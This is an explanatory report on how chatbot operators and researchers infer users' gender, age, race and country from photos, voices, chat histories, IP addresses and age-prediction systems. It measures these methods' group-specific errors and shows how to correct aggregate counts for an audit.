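| *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers*, Gab users | about 174,000 | 35,493 | 20% |

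These shares are probably too high, since some of the faces belong to someone other than the account's owner.

A chatbot operator wouldn't lose accounts because of changed pictures, since it holds the current one, but that picture may be old. A photo uploaded ten years ago makes someone look ten years younger, and a photo from before a gender transition may suggest the wrong gender.

### Accuracy of the commercial tools

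*Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools for Inferring Gender, Age, and Race* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) compared Face++ with services from IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. On 373 Twitter photos, Microsoft got the gender right for 99%, Amazon for 98%, Face++ for 93% and IBM for 78%. The tools were much less accurate on age. On a separate set of 94 photos, Microsoft chose the right age group for 66%, and the others for about 40% or less.

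These photos were easier to classify than average because Jung and colleagues kept only those on which three crowdworkers agreed. The researchers also scored the tools against the crowdworkers' answers, so the test measured how well the tools matched human perception.

*Who Makes Trends?* (2017) found lower accuracy for Face++ on Twitter photos: 88% for gender, 79% for race and 68% for age group, again compared with human judgements. The tool's average confidence was 95% for gender and 86% for race, both about seven points above its accuracy, so an auditor who used these scores as probabilities would be too sure of the labels.

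An and Weber instead compared Face++ with what users wrote about themselves. Among users whose biography contained a word such as "wife" or "mother", Face++ labelled 82% as female. Among those with a word such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% as male. This check is closer to what an audit needs, because photos of the wrong person also count as errors. The biographies aren't a perfect standard either, since "girl dad" contains a word from each list. Only a quarter of the age estimates were within three years of the age in the biography, and three quarters were within 11 years.

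Researchers can raise accuracy by classifying fewer people. *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (2017) dropped photos on which Face++ and Microsoft disagreed about gender. The remaining labels were right for over 98% of men and 96% of women in a test on Flickr users. Like a strict cut-off for names, this leaves more users unclassified, and they may differ from the rest.

### Errors by skin tone and gender

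As with the name tools, high overall accuracy can hide large errors for one group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of face photos and 86.2% of another. It also tested commercial gender classifiers by skin type and gender together. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

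Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of darker-skinned women and men as users, and the tool mislabels 34.7% of the women as men but labels all the men correctly. Women would then make up about a quarter of the darker-skinned users labeled as men. In an audit, any difference in how the chatbot serves these women and men would look smaller than it is.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) found in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* that DeepFace, another face-analysis tool, also tended to label women as men. They fed the error rates of several inference tools, including DeepFace, into an algorithm that reorders ranked lists to represent groups fairly. In some cases, the wrong labels put a group at a disadvantage it hadn't had in the original list.

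*How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) found that face services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft made more errors on photos of people who were older, darker-skinned or dimly lit. They also made more errors on masculine-presenting people than on feminine-presenting people in all but one of the datasets.

A face tool with only "male" and "female" labels misclassifies every nonbinary user, as Genderize.io does. For transgender users, the result depends on how the tool classifies their appearance. Dong and Wang cite a 2019 study by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, which found that face-analysis systems in effect reduce gender to how a person presents. They also cite work from 2023 in which details such as background colours still predicted gender after the researchers removed the person from the image. A tool that relies on such details may fail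 on a different kind of photo.

Some vendors have withdrawn these labels. Google dropped "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision image labels in February 2020, saying that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. In June 2022, Microsoft said it would retire age and gender prediction from its Azure Face service, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. Microsoft's tool had been the most accurate at classifying gender in the 2018 comparison, so low overall accuracy was probably not the main reason for its decision.

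### M3 and the use of text alongside photos

*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) presents M3, a system that uses a Twitter user's photo, username, screen name and biography to predict their gender, which of four age bands they fall into, and whether the account belongs to an organisation. It works in 32 languages.

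One neural network processes the photo, others process the three pieces of text character by character, and further layers combine the results. During training, Wang and colleagues hid an average of one of the four inputs so that M3 would also work for accounts with no photo or no biography.

To get training labels, Wang and colleagues searched biographies for phrases such as "26 y/o dude" and then masked the telltale word so that M3 had to use other clues. Most of these users wrote in English. For other languages, they used the photo network to label some of 37 million unlabelled profiles and trained the text networks on its most confident labels, reasoning that signs of age and gender vary less across cultures in photos than in text. But the text networks could also learn the photo network's confident mistakes.

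The table below gives M3's macro-F1 scores on 4,732 profiles across the 32 languages. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Macro-F1 averages the groups' F1 scores, counting small groups as much as large ones.

| Inputs | Gender | Age band | Person or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and text | 0.915 | 0.425 | 0.898 |
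| Text only | 0.862 | 0.372 | 0.822 |
| Photo only | 0.837 | 0.359 | 0.892 |
| Random guessing | 0.494 | 0.211 | 0.466 |

M3 predicted gender well but age poorly. Its age scores varied a lot by language, from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh. The photo helped most in recognising organisations, perhaps because many use a logo. In a separate test, M3 recognised 80.7% of organisation accounts, compared with 64.4% for the best earlier tool.

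On the *Gender Shades* photos, M3 labelled 14% of darker-skinned women as men, but only 0.3% of darker-skinned men as women. This was a clear improvement on the worst commercial result of 2018, though the errors still fell mostly on the same group. (The paper's text names darker-skinned men as M3's weakest group, but its own table shows that the errors were on women.)

Wang and colleagues then used M3's labels to estimate the population of European regions from their Twitter users. This requires the inclusion probability π(a, g), which is the share of people of age a and gender g who are on Twitter. If M(a, g) is the number of Twitter users in that group, the region's population is

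N = Σ M(a, g) / π(a, g),

where the sum runs over all the groups. If 10% of men in their thirties use Twitter, for example, each of them stands for ten people. They estimated the inclusion probabilities from regions with a known population and tested them on regions they had left out. The average error was 88% when they used only the total number of Twitter users and 54% when they used the inferred groups. A different model, which also used census counts for each age and gender, reduced it to 33%. But when they left out a whole country, that model's error was 81%.

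A chatbot audit usually doesn't need users to be reweighted to match a country's population, because it concerns the people who use the chatbot. Reweighting would estimate something else, such as how well the chatbot might serve the country if everyone used it.

### Vision-language models since 2025

An operator can now ask a general-purpose model to describe the person in a photo. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models on two collections of recorded conversations, using up to 120 images per group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models, Gemma 3n and Qwen 2.5 Omni, identified gender correctly for 94% to 99% of people. Their accuracy for women and men differed by at most five percentage points. The fourth model, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, was right for 95% of people in one collection but only 49% in the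 other, no better than chance.

None of the models refused to label the images, even though Google had removed gender labels from Cloud Vision six years earlier. An operator can therefore still get gender labels from a general-purpose model after a vendor removes them from a dedicated service.

These results suggest that gender labels have become more accurate overall since 2018. They don't show whether the gap for darker-skinned women has closed, because Elobaid gives gender accuracy for women and men but doesn't break it down by skin tone.

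Age is still difficult to estimate. Gemini's estimate was within five years of the true age for 54% of people in one collection and 63% in the other. In the collection with a separate group for people aged 70 and over, Gemini was right for 40% of that group and the other three models for 8% to 32%. Some models also gave nearly everyone the same skin tone. Qwen assigned type 3 on a six-point scale to at least 96% of the images in each collection, while Gemini was within one step of the right type for about 90%.

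Race is also hard to infer when there are more than a few categories. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested models on about 2,000 photos from FairFace, which covers seven racial groups. The best model, InternVL2.5-8B, matched the race labels for 69% of the photos. All the models did poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces, and two of them labelled most Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. FairFace's labels record how annotators perceived each face, so a model could match every label and still be wrong about how some people identify.

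Accuracy also depended on how tightly the photo was cropped. MMaDA, a newer type of model that fills in its answer over several passes, identified 92% of men but only 69% of women when the photo was cropped tightly around the face. The gap almost disappeared with a looser crop. Conventional models had gender gaps of only one to three points with the tight crop. Most models of the newer type did worse on race than conventional ones.

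Both studies used small or outdated models, so a large operator could probably get better results today, but it would still have to measure them on its own users.

### Selection by who shows a face

Even a perfect classifier can only label people who show their face, so its estimates will be skewed if some groups do so more often than others. Suppose a chatbot has 500 women and 500 men as users, and 40% of the women but only 20% of the men have a photo of themselves. The classifier would correctly label 200 women and 100 men, and the estimated share of women would be 67% instead of 50%.

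Auditing only users who have a photo can also reverse a disparity. Suppose half of the women have a photo, and the chatbot succeeds for 80% of them but only 60% of the other women. This could be because people who fill in their profile are perhaps more experienced. The chatbot succeeds for 75% of men, with or without a photo. Women's overall success rate is 70%, five points below men's, but an audit of users with photos would find women five points ahead.

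There is some evidence that people don't choose their profile pictures at random. Ungar and co-authors studied over 66,000 Twitter users and found that profile pictures varied with personality, as estimated from the users' tweets. For instance, agreeable and conscientious users showed more positive emotion in their pictures.

Estimates of Twitter's gender mix show how hard it is to detect this selection from the results alone. Women made up 48% of the users with a detected face in An and Weber's New York sample and 53% of the labelled users in the US sample of Messias and colleagues. In the earlier study by Mislove and colleagues, 28% of the users with a recognised first name had a female one. Twitter's users may have changed, the samples may have differed, or women may have been more willing to show a face than to give a recognisable name. An auditor can't separate these explanations without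 self-reported groups for some users who have no photo.

### Chatbot photos, uploads and voices

Photos are probably less useful for chatbots than for social media. Few people have a reason to add a profile photo to a chatbot account, since other users don't see it. M3 also uses the screen name and biography, which most chatbots don't ask for. With only the username, its macro-F1 score for gender on Twitter accounts was 0.828, about the same as older name-based tools.

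Chatbot users do upload other images, but these often show someone else. A parent may upload a photo of a child's rash, and a student may ask about a portrait of a politician. Someone restoring family pictures may upload dozens of faces, none of them their own. Choosing the face that appears most often doesn't reliably identify the user, because that face could belong to their partner or child. Photos of children would also make the age estimates too low.

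Users who upload photos of faces are a selected group too, and they may use the chatbot for different tasks than other users do. An audit limited to them would mostly measure how well the chatbot answers questions about pictures of people. Faces may also be subject to stricter laws than names.

Uploaded faces are a better proxy when the audit is about the people in the pictures. To test whether a chatbot describes photos of women and men differently, an auditor needs the perceived gender of the person shown, regardless of who uploaded the photo.

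A voice is more likely than a face in an image to be the user's own, but only some users speak to the chatbot. In Elobaid's tests, Gemini identified gender correctly for over 99% of speakers in longer recordings. In clips of 1 to 15 seconds, it was right for 80% of women and 90% of men. Phi-4 labelled almost no male voices correctly in either set.

Age estimates from voices gave a badly wrong age mix. The longer recordings had equal numbers of speakers in four age groups, so 25% were under 30 and 25% were 50 or older. Gemini's estimates put 56% of the speakers under 30 and only 3% at 50 or older.

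## Inferring demographics from conversations and account behaviour

Many chatbot users have no profile photo or usable account name, but nearly all write messages. Long before chatbots became popular, researchers were inferring age and gender from people's writing, mostly blogs and social media posts.

The simplest method counts words from a fixed list. If women use certain words more often than men on average, an analyst can count those words in a person's posts and see which group's average is closer. A classifier learns its own list instead. Researchers train it on posts by people whose gender they know, and it gives each word a positive weight if women use it more and a negative weight if men do. To classify someone new, it adds up the weights of the words they used. The total, z, becomes a probability through the formula

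P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose "husband" has a weight of 1.2, "lol" 0.3 and "league" −0.8. A person who uses each word once has a total of 0.7, which gives a 0.67 probability of being a woman, even if that person is a man writing about his husband.

Some people don't write the way others expect of their group. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), Nguyen and colleagues had thousands of players of an online game guess the gender and age of Twitter users from their tweets alone. More than 10% of the users wrote in a way that the players didn't associate with the users' sex, and players often underestimated the ages of older users. A classifier can classify these users correctly only if it finds cues that the players missed. In this sense, text measures perceived group more closely than self-reported group.

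### Asking a language model

An analyst can now skip the training step and give a person's messages to a general-purpose language model. The prompt specifies the attribute to predict and the allowed labels. The model writes two or three sentences of reasons, then gives a label.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this method on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They recruited the users through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and collected the histories in February 2026. A survey recorded each user's age and country. Gender came from Clickworker's records, which allow only "male" or "female".

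Zaman and Garimella tested whether chat histories still reveal who users are without the messages in which they describe themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two". They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, flag every such message. They deleted these, then asked the same model to infer the user's gender, age bracket and country from the rest. They repeated this twenty times for each attribute, starting with the first 5% of a user's history and adding 5% each time.

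An auditor has no reason to delete these statements, so an audit could probably do somewhat better than this test. But the improvement may be small, because people rarely state their gender to a chatbot. The model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages, mostly for details about jobs, studies, habits or moods. It classified only about one message in a thousand (about 1,160 in total) as mainly about the user's gender, and about one in 200 as mainly about their age. Some statements about gender probably fell under other categories, such as family life.

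Self-descriptions can also be misleading. One donor's message that began "I am a Bird" was a riddle, which the model handled correctly. Such cases are harder to spot when a user pastes in a cover letter they are editing for a friend.

### Accuracy by group

Zaman and Garimella summarise their results with weighted F1, which averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to group size, whereas the macro-F1 scores for M3 weight all groups equally. Each group's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For gender, F1 was 0.61 for the 360 women and 0.84 for the 697 men, which gives a weighted F1 of (360 × 0.61 + 697 × 0.84) / 1,057 = 0.76. Weighted F1 was 0.86 for country and 0.51 for age.

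The recall figures are more useful for an audit:

| Self-reported group | Users | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Men | 697 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| India | 456 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
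| Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men but only 56 of the 697 men as women, so its labels made the donors look more male than they were. It gave no valid answer for a few others, which Zaman and Garimella counted as errors.

Overall, 76% of the gender labels were correct. Labelling everyone a man would have been right for 66% of the donors, so reading months of conversation improved accuracy by only about ten percentage points. Weighted F1 shows a larger improvement, from 0.52 to 0.76, because labelling everyone a man gives an F1 score of zero for women.

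The model did worse on age. It didn't identify any of the 59 donors aged 45 or over, so an audit using these labels would have no correctly labelled older users to compare with younger ones. The test also can't show how well the method would work on people of retirement age. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which studied the same donors, reports that 50 of the 59 were under 55 and only one was 65 or over.

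Longer histories improved accuracy less than one might expect. Gender accuracy was already 73% with the first 5% of a history, about 20 messages for a typical donor. For women, it was 46% with a quarter of the history and 50% with all of it. Country accuracy rose more, from 59% to 81%, but for Brazilians it fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it. An auditor therefore can't assume that labels for heavy users are always more reliable.

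Zaman and Garimella also trained a conventional classifier, XGBoost, on the donors' word frequencies, writing style, topics and sentiment. It did worse than Llama on gender (0.64 against 0.76) and country (0.52 against 0.86), but nearly matched it on age (0.48 against 0.51). XGBoost had the advantage of learning from donors whose groups were known, but a thousand people is a small training set. An operator with self-reported ages for many more users might predict age better with a conventional classifier than with a general-purpose model.

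Newer language models may also be more accurate. Zaman and Garimella used a compressed version of Llama 3.3, which came out in 2024. In their preliminary test on 100 cases per attribute, accuracy on gender rose with model size, from 62% for the smallest model to 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. But newer models may refuse more often, as Claude Haiku did with names, and may refuse more for some groups than for others.

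### Four stereotypes in the model's reasons

To see what the labels were based on, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations, 200 for each attribute. They found four recurring assumptions:

- Technical topics suggest a man. The model cited questions about Linux, programming, cybersecurity and finance.
- Technical skill suggests a Westerner. The model placed some Nigerian and Pakistani developers in the United States or Britain because they seemed so proficient.
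- Fluent English suggests an American, unless the messages contain local slang or a local currency.
- An interest in current technology suggests a young person. The model placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets.

A language model's stated reasons aren't always what produced its answer, so these explanations are only suggestive. The errors mostly fit them, since the model missed women far more often than men and missed every older user. But the single worked example in each prompt could also have contributed, since the gender example ended in the label "Male" and the age example in "18–24". A stronger test would replace the technical questions in a woman's history with other questions and see whether her label changes.

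The assumptions about Westerners explain only some of the model's errors on country. The model got the country wrong for 200 donors, including 51 Nigerians and 89 Pakistanis, and it named the United States or Britain for 113. Its precision for India implies that it also labelled about 60 donors from the other three countries as Indian. Many of these were probably Pakistanis, who share languages and much popular culture with northern India.

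Some of the assumptions about gender and age are true on average. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 donors in the same four countries. Men asked more often for technical help, and women for help with writing and practical matters. In Pakistan, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 20% of men's. Younger users concentrated on education and programming, and older users on finance, careers and civic topics.

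A model that relies on these differences will be right more often than chance, but it will tend to mislabel women who write code and older people who use new software. The women it labels correctly will tend to be those who ask about things other than code, so an audit that uses its labels to compare women and men would partly be comparing topics.

Zaman and Garimella see two harms in these results: people who fit the model's assumptions lose their privacy, and people who don't are mislabelled. Accuracy high enough to threaten privacy can still be too low for an audit. Labels that are right three times in four may be good enough for targeting advertisements, but an auditor needs to find more than half of the women.

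### Chats compared with searches and videos

Of the Indian donors, 212 also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. The table gives the weighted F1 for each source and includes four attributes that the main test didn't cover.

| Source | Gender | Age bracket | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
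| Google searches | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference. Zaman and Garimella suggest that people reveal these traits in longer accounts of their lives, while searches reveal religion and income more directly. For example, people looked up specific prayers on YouTube. The donors also reported their caste, but Zaman and Garimella chose not to have the model infer it because that could legitimise caste profiling.

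The model was hardly any better at identifying women here than in the main test, although its gender scores were much higher. Only 38 of the 212 donors were women, so weighted F1 mostly reflects how well the model did on men. From ChatGPT histories, it identified 20 of the 38 women, a recall of 0.53 compared with 0.50 in the main test. It identified 23 from Google searches, but a difference of three women is too small to show that searches are a better source. The model did not identify any of the 18 users aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

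### Network location and language

An IP address is usually better evidence of a user's country than the text of their conversations. A chatbot operator receives one with every request, and commercial databases list which internet provider uses each block of addresses and roughly where. An operator that looked up the Pakistani donors' addresses would probably have placed far more than half of the donors in the right country.

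This lookup fails when the address belongs to something other than the user's own connection. With a VPN, the operator sees the location of the VPN's server. An office may send all its staff's traffic through headquarters. A mobile network may route a whole region through one city, in which case the lookup usually gives the wrong city but the right country.

VPNs distort user counts most for countries with few users. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in the United States and 20,000 in the Netherlands, and 1% of the American users connect through Dutch servers. The American count falls by 1%, but the Dutch count rises from 20,000 to 30,000, and a third of the apparent Dutch users are in the United States. If a government blocks the chatbot, most of the remaining users there may be on VPNs, and the operator will count them in other countries.

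An operator can detect some VPN use by comparing the IP address with the device's time zone. A browser set to Karachi time with a Dutch IP address suggests a VPN, though the user could also be a Pakistani traveller who hasn't changed the clock.

Even a correct location doesn't establish a user's nationality or ethnicity. A Nigerian student in London and the student's British classmates all have British addresses. Within a country, the location is usually too coarse to improve much on an estimate from the surname alone, as the BISG examples showed.

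Language can separate groups that share a location, but how well it does so depends on who else speaks the language. In Zaman and Garimella's test, Portuguese was a strong sign of Brazil, and 98% of the users the model labelled Brazilian were Brazilian. But the sample had no donors from Portugal, Angola or Mozambique, and the model would be less precise on a global chatbot, which has users in such places. English is much less informative, since a fluent English speaker could be from Nigeria, Pakistan or Britain.

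A message may also not be in the user's own language. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that translation between Urdu and English was the most common topic in Pakistan. If a user pastes in long English documents and asks for them in Urdu, a count of languages will classify that user as an English speaker. The language of the user's instructions would be a better guide than that of the whole message, but the operator would have to separate the instructions from the pasted text. The browser's language setting avoids this problem, although many people leave it on whatever the device came with.

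### Time of use, account age and saved memories

The times at which someone uses a chatbot can suggest their age. A user who is inactive during school hours, starts at four in the afternoon and stops in the summer may be a pupil, but may also be a teacher. The topics of their conversations don't necessarily help, because teachers and parents ask about homework too.

The age of an account can set a lower limit on its owner's age. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and, according to OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, is meant for people aged 13 and over. Someone who followed that rule and opened an account in the first week is now at least 17. A new account doesn't set such a limit, since people of any age can open one.

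When a stated age is wrong, it is usually too high. A 15-year-old who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to enter an earlier birth date, but few adults have a reason to claim to be 15.

ChatGPT's saved memories, short notes about the user that it keeps for later conversations, are another possible source. An operator could search them for an age or a family role without processing the full history. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of the entries without an explicit request from the user, and that it turned passing health complaints into lasting diagnoses. If it does the same with demographic details, it could store a wrong guess about a user as a fact.

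### OpenAI's age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that uses such signals to decide which ChatGPT users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model's inputs include how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in autumn 2026, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

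The prediction can override the birth date that a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. An adult who has used the normal version for months may be moved to the teen version, which restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes the current teen version, launched in August 2026. Anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 also goes into it automatically.

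OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. If its age-prediction system isn't confident or has incomplete information, OpenAI treats the user as under 18. Adults can correct this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, and OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

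Neither OpenAI's announcement of the rollout nor its help page gives an error rate. The only figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to Keegan's summary in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the system had classified minors as adults 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says this was the rate "at one point", so it may have changed since. OpenAI told the Journal that the system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

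TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported the opposite error: the system had labelled some adults as teenagers, and some of them saw the identity check as an invasion of privacy. There is no published rate for this error. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

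### Why a safety label gives a biased age count

Treating doubtful users as minors may be sensible for safety, since showing sexual content to a child is worse than restricting an adult for a few days. But the resulting labels are a poor way to count minors. Suppose a system gives each of 100 users a 30% probability of being under 18, and these probabilities are accurate. About 30 of the users are minors, but a system that treats every doubtful case as a minor will label all 100 as minors.

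The estimated number of minors depends on how many minors the system misses and how many adults it mislabels. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and the system misses 12% of the minors, as in the Journal's report. It labels the other 88 correctly, so the count will be right only if it also mislabels exactly 12 of the 900 adults, or 1.3%. If it mislabels 5% of adults, the count is 88 + 45 = 133, and about a third of the users labelled as minors are adults. If it mislabels 10%, the count is 178, and about half are adults.

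The adults mislabelled as minors probably aren't typical adults. The system has the least information about people who opened their account recently or rarely use it, so it may be more likely to label them minors by default. An auditor who compared "minors" with "adults" would then partly be comparing new users with experienced ones. The label also changes what the chatbot will do, so a higher refusal rate for "minors" may just be the teen restrictions working as intended.

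Identity checks remove only some of these errors, because teenagers who pass as adults have a reason not to verify their age. Adults placed in the teen version do have a reason to verify, so the count of minors falls as they do and could end up too low. Some adults will still stay in the teen version because they don't want to send a selfie, don't mind the restrictions or have an account for which verification isn't available.

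The verified ages would make a poor validation sample for the same reason. ChatGPT's settings don't show the option to verify to users the system has classified as adults, so those who verify are mostly users it labelled as minors. OpenAI could use their ages to estimate how many of those labels are wrong, if it allowed for the people who never verify. To estimate how many minors the system misses, OpenAI would need the true ages of a random sample of users labelled as adults.

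## Turning individual guesses into an estimate of the user mix

The simplest estimate of the user mix is a count of the labels, but it is right only if the mistakes in each direction cancel. They didn't cancel when Zaman and Garimella had a language model infer gender from donated ChatGPT histories:

| Recorded gender | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (360) | 181 | 165 | 14 |
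| Men (697) | 56 | 623 | 18 |

The model labelled 237 donors as women and 788 as men. Counting these labels gives an estimate of 23% women, below the true share of 34%, because the model mislabelled 109 more women than men.

Whether a count is too high or too low depends on both the true mix and the method. With the same error rates and 1,000 users, 150 of them women, the model would label about 70 women as men and about 70 men as women, so the errors would cancel and the count would be right. If all the users were men, it would still label about 8% of them as women.

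Counting labels also makes changes look smaller than they are. Suppose the share of women among a chatbot's users rose from 20% to 50%. At these error rates, the share labelled as women would rise only from 17% to 30%, less than half of the actual change.

### Correcting the count

An analyst who knows how often the method is wrong for each group can correct the count. For women, this requires the recall, r, and the false-positive rate, f, which is the share of men whom the method labels as women. If p is the true share of women, the share labelled as women, L, has two parts, the women labelled correctly and the men labelled wrongly:

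L = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (L − f) / (r − f).

All three inputs have to describe the same people, so the 32 donors without a valid label drop out of each. Among the rest, recall was 181 / 346 = 0.523 and the false-positive rate was 56 / 679 = 0.082. (Recall over all 360 women was 0.50, because the model gave no valid label for 14 of them.) The corrected share is

(0.231 − 0.082) / (0.523 − 0.082) = 0.34,

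which matches the true share. It had to match, because the error rates came from the same donors whose mix the formula was estimating. An operator would measure the error rates on a validation sample and apply them to everyone else, and the result would be right only if the rates were the same for both.

Error rates can differ even within one study. Of the 212 Indian donors who also shared their search histories, 38, or 18%, were women. From their ChatGPT histories, the model labelled 20 of the women and 5 of the 174 men as women, so the labelled share was 25 / 212 = 12%. Correcting this with the error rates from the full sample gives (0.118 − 0.082) / (0.523 − 0.082) = 8%, which is further from the true 18% than the uncorrected 12%. Recall was almost the same in both samples, at 0.53 and 0.52. The correction failed because the false-positive rate was only 3% among these Indian men, compared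 with 8% in the full sample.

When most users are men, an error in the false-positive rate matters more than an equal error in recall, because the false-positive rate applies to more people. In the full sample, an error of one percentage point moves the corrected share of women by about 1.5 points if it is in the false-positive rate and about 0.8 points if it is in recall. An auditor with limited money for a validation sample should therefore spend some of it on sampling men.

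The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the model labelled only 5% of a new group of users as women, the corrected share would be −7%. This would be a clear sign that the error rates don't fit the new group, but a wrong answer between 0% and 100% can't be recognised from the number alone.

Correction is impossible if the method can't tell the groups apart at all, because r − f is then zero. Zaman and Garimella's model came close to this for people aged 45 or over. It identified none of them, so its labels would look much the same whether this group made up 5% or 30% of a chatbot's users.

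### Assigning the likeliest group

Analysts often turn probabilities into labels by picking each user's most likely group, which can distort the totals even if every probability is accurate. Suppose a method gives 20 users a 90% probability of being Black and 80 users a 30% probability. The expected number of Black users is 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.3 = 42, but picking the most likely group for each user gives 20. With a cut-off of 80%, the analyst would leave the 80 uncertain users unclassified and label all the remaining users Black.

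*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) measured this distortion in a commercial voter file from the vendor TargetSmart, which labels most voters with their most likely race. The paper compared these labels with the self-reported race of 6.4 million voters in North Carolina. The labels undercounted Black voters by about 410,000, or 28.2%. Of that undercount, 16.3 percentage points arose because the vendor's probabilities of being Black were too low, and the other 11.9 came from picking the most likely race.

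Adding up the probabilities avoids the second problem but not the first. The table shows the error in each group's count under both methods:

| Self-reported group | Adding up probabilities | Counting likeliest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −16.3% | −28.2% |
| Asian | +10.8% | −20.1% |
| Native American | +64.4% | −32.8% |

Adding up the probabilities gave better estimates for Black and Asian voters than picking each person's most likely group, but worse estimates for Native American voters. The vendor's probabilities greatly overstated the number of Native Americans. Picking the most likely group happened to offset this because few people had "Native American" as their most likely group.

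The vendor's labels also undercounted people of color relative to its own probabilities in 48 of the 50 states, and the gap tended to be larger in states with larger White majorities. Within North Carolina, the labels made mostly White counties look even more White. A chatbot operator that assigned each user the most likely label would probably also undercount a minority most in the places where its share is smallest.

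A strict cut-off made the estimated group shares less accurate. When Dong and colleagues kept only the voters whose most likely group had a probability of at least 80%, the accuracy of individual labels rose from 84.4% to 92.8%, but they lost 32.1% of the voters. The absolute errors in the groups' shares of the electorate summed to 35 percentage points with the cut-off, 15 when they assigned every voter to the most likely group, and 7 when they added up each group's probabilities across voters.

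If an analyst needs a label for every person, Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the labels jointly so that their totals match the summed probabilities. This lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. Assigning each person a group at random, in proportion to the probabilities, also gets the totals right on average, but was 77.6% accurate. An analyst who only needs to estimate the mix can use the summed probabilities without labels.

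### When adding up probabilities works

Adding up the users' probabilities of belonging to each group gives the right mix when the probabilities are calibrated for those users. For example, about 30% of the users with a 30% probability of belonging to a group should belong to it. Probabilities from a name table may be right only for the people in the table, as with the name Leslie.

Suppose a table covers equal numbers of women and men and divides their names into two lists. List A contains the names of 90% of the women and 10% of the men, and list B contains the rest. Someone with a list A name therefore has a 90% probability of being a woman, and someone with a list B name has a 10% probability. Suppose also that a chatbot has 200 women and 800 men as users. If names are as common within each gender as in the table, 180 of the women and 80 of the men have list A names. Labeling each user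 with their more likely gender gives 260 women, or 26%. Adding up each user's probability of being a woman gives 260 × 0.9 + 740 × 0.1 = 308, or 31%, which is further from the true 20%.

Adding up the probabilities does worse because it pulls the estimate towards the table's 50% mix. The correction formula gives the right answer: (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20. The recall and false-positive rate come directly from the table, so the formula needs no validation sample, but it works only if each name is as common among the chatbot's women and men as among the women and men in the table.

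When a language model returns only a label, as in Zaman and Garimella's study, the analyst has no probabilities to add up. The analyst could ask the model for probabilities instead, but would still have to check that they were calibrated.

### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known estimates of a chatbot's user mix are OpenAI's, which count labels based on first names. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT*, the working paper behind the early figures, that the first users were disproportionately male and that the gender gap then narrowed sharply.

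| Period | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About 80% of weekly active users had typically masculine names |
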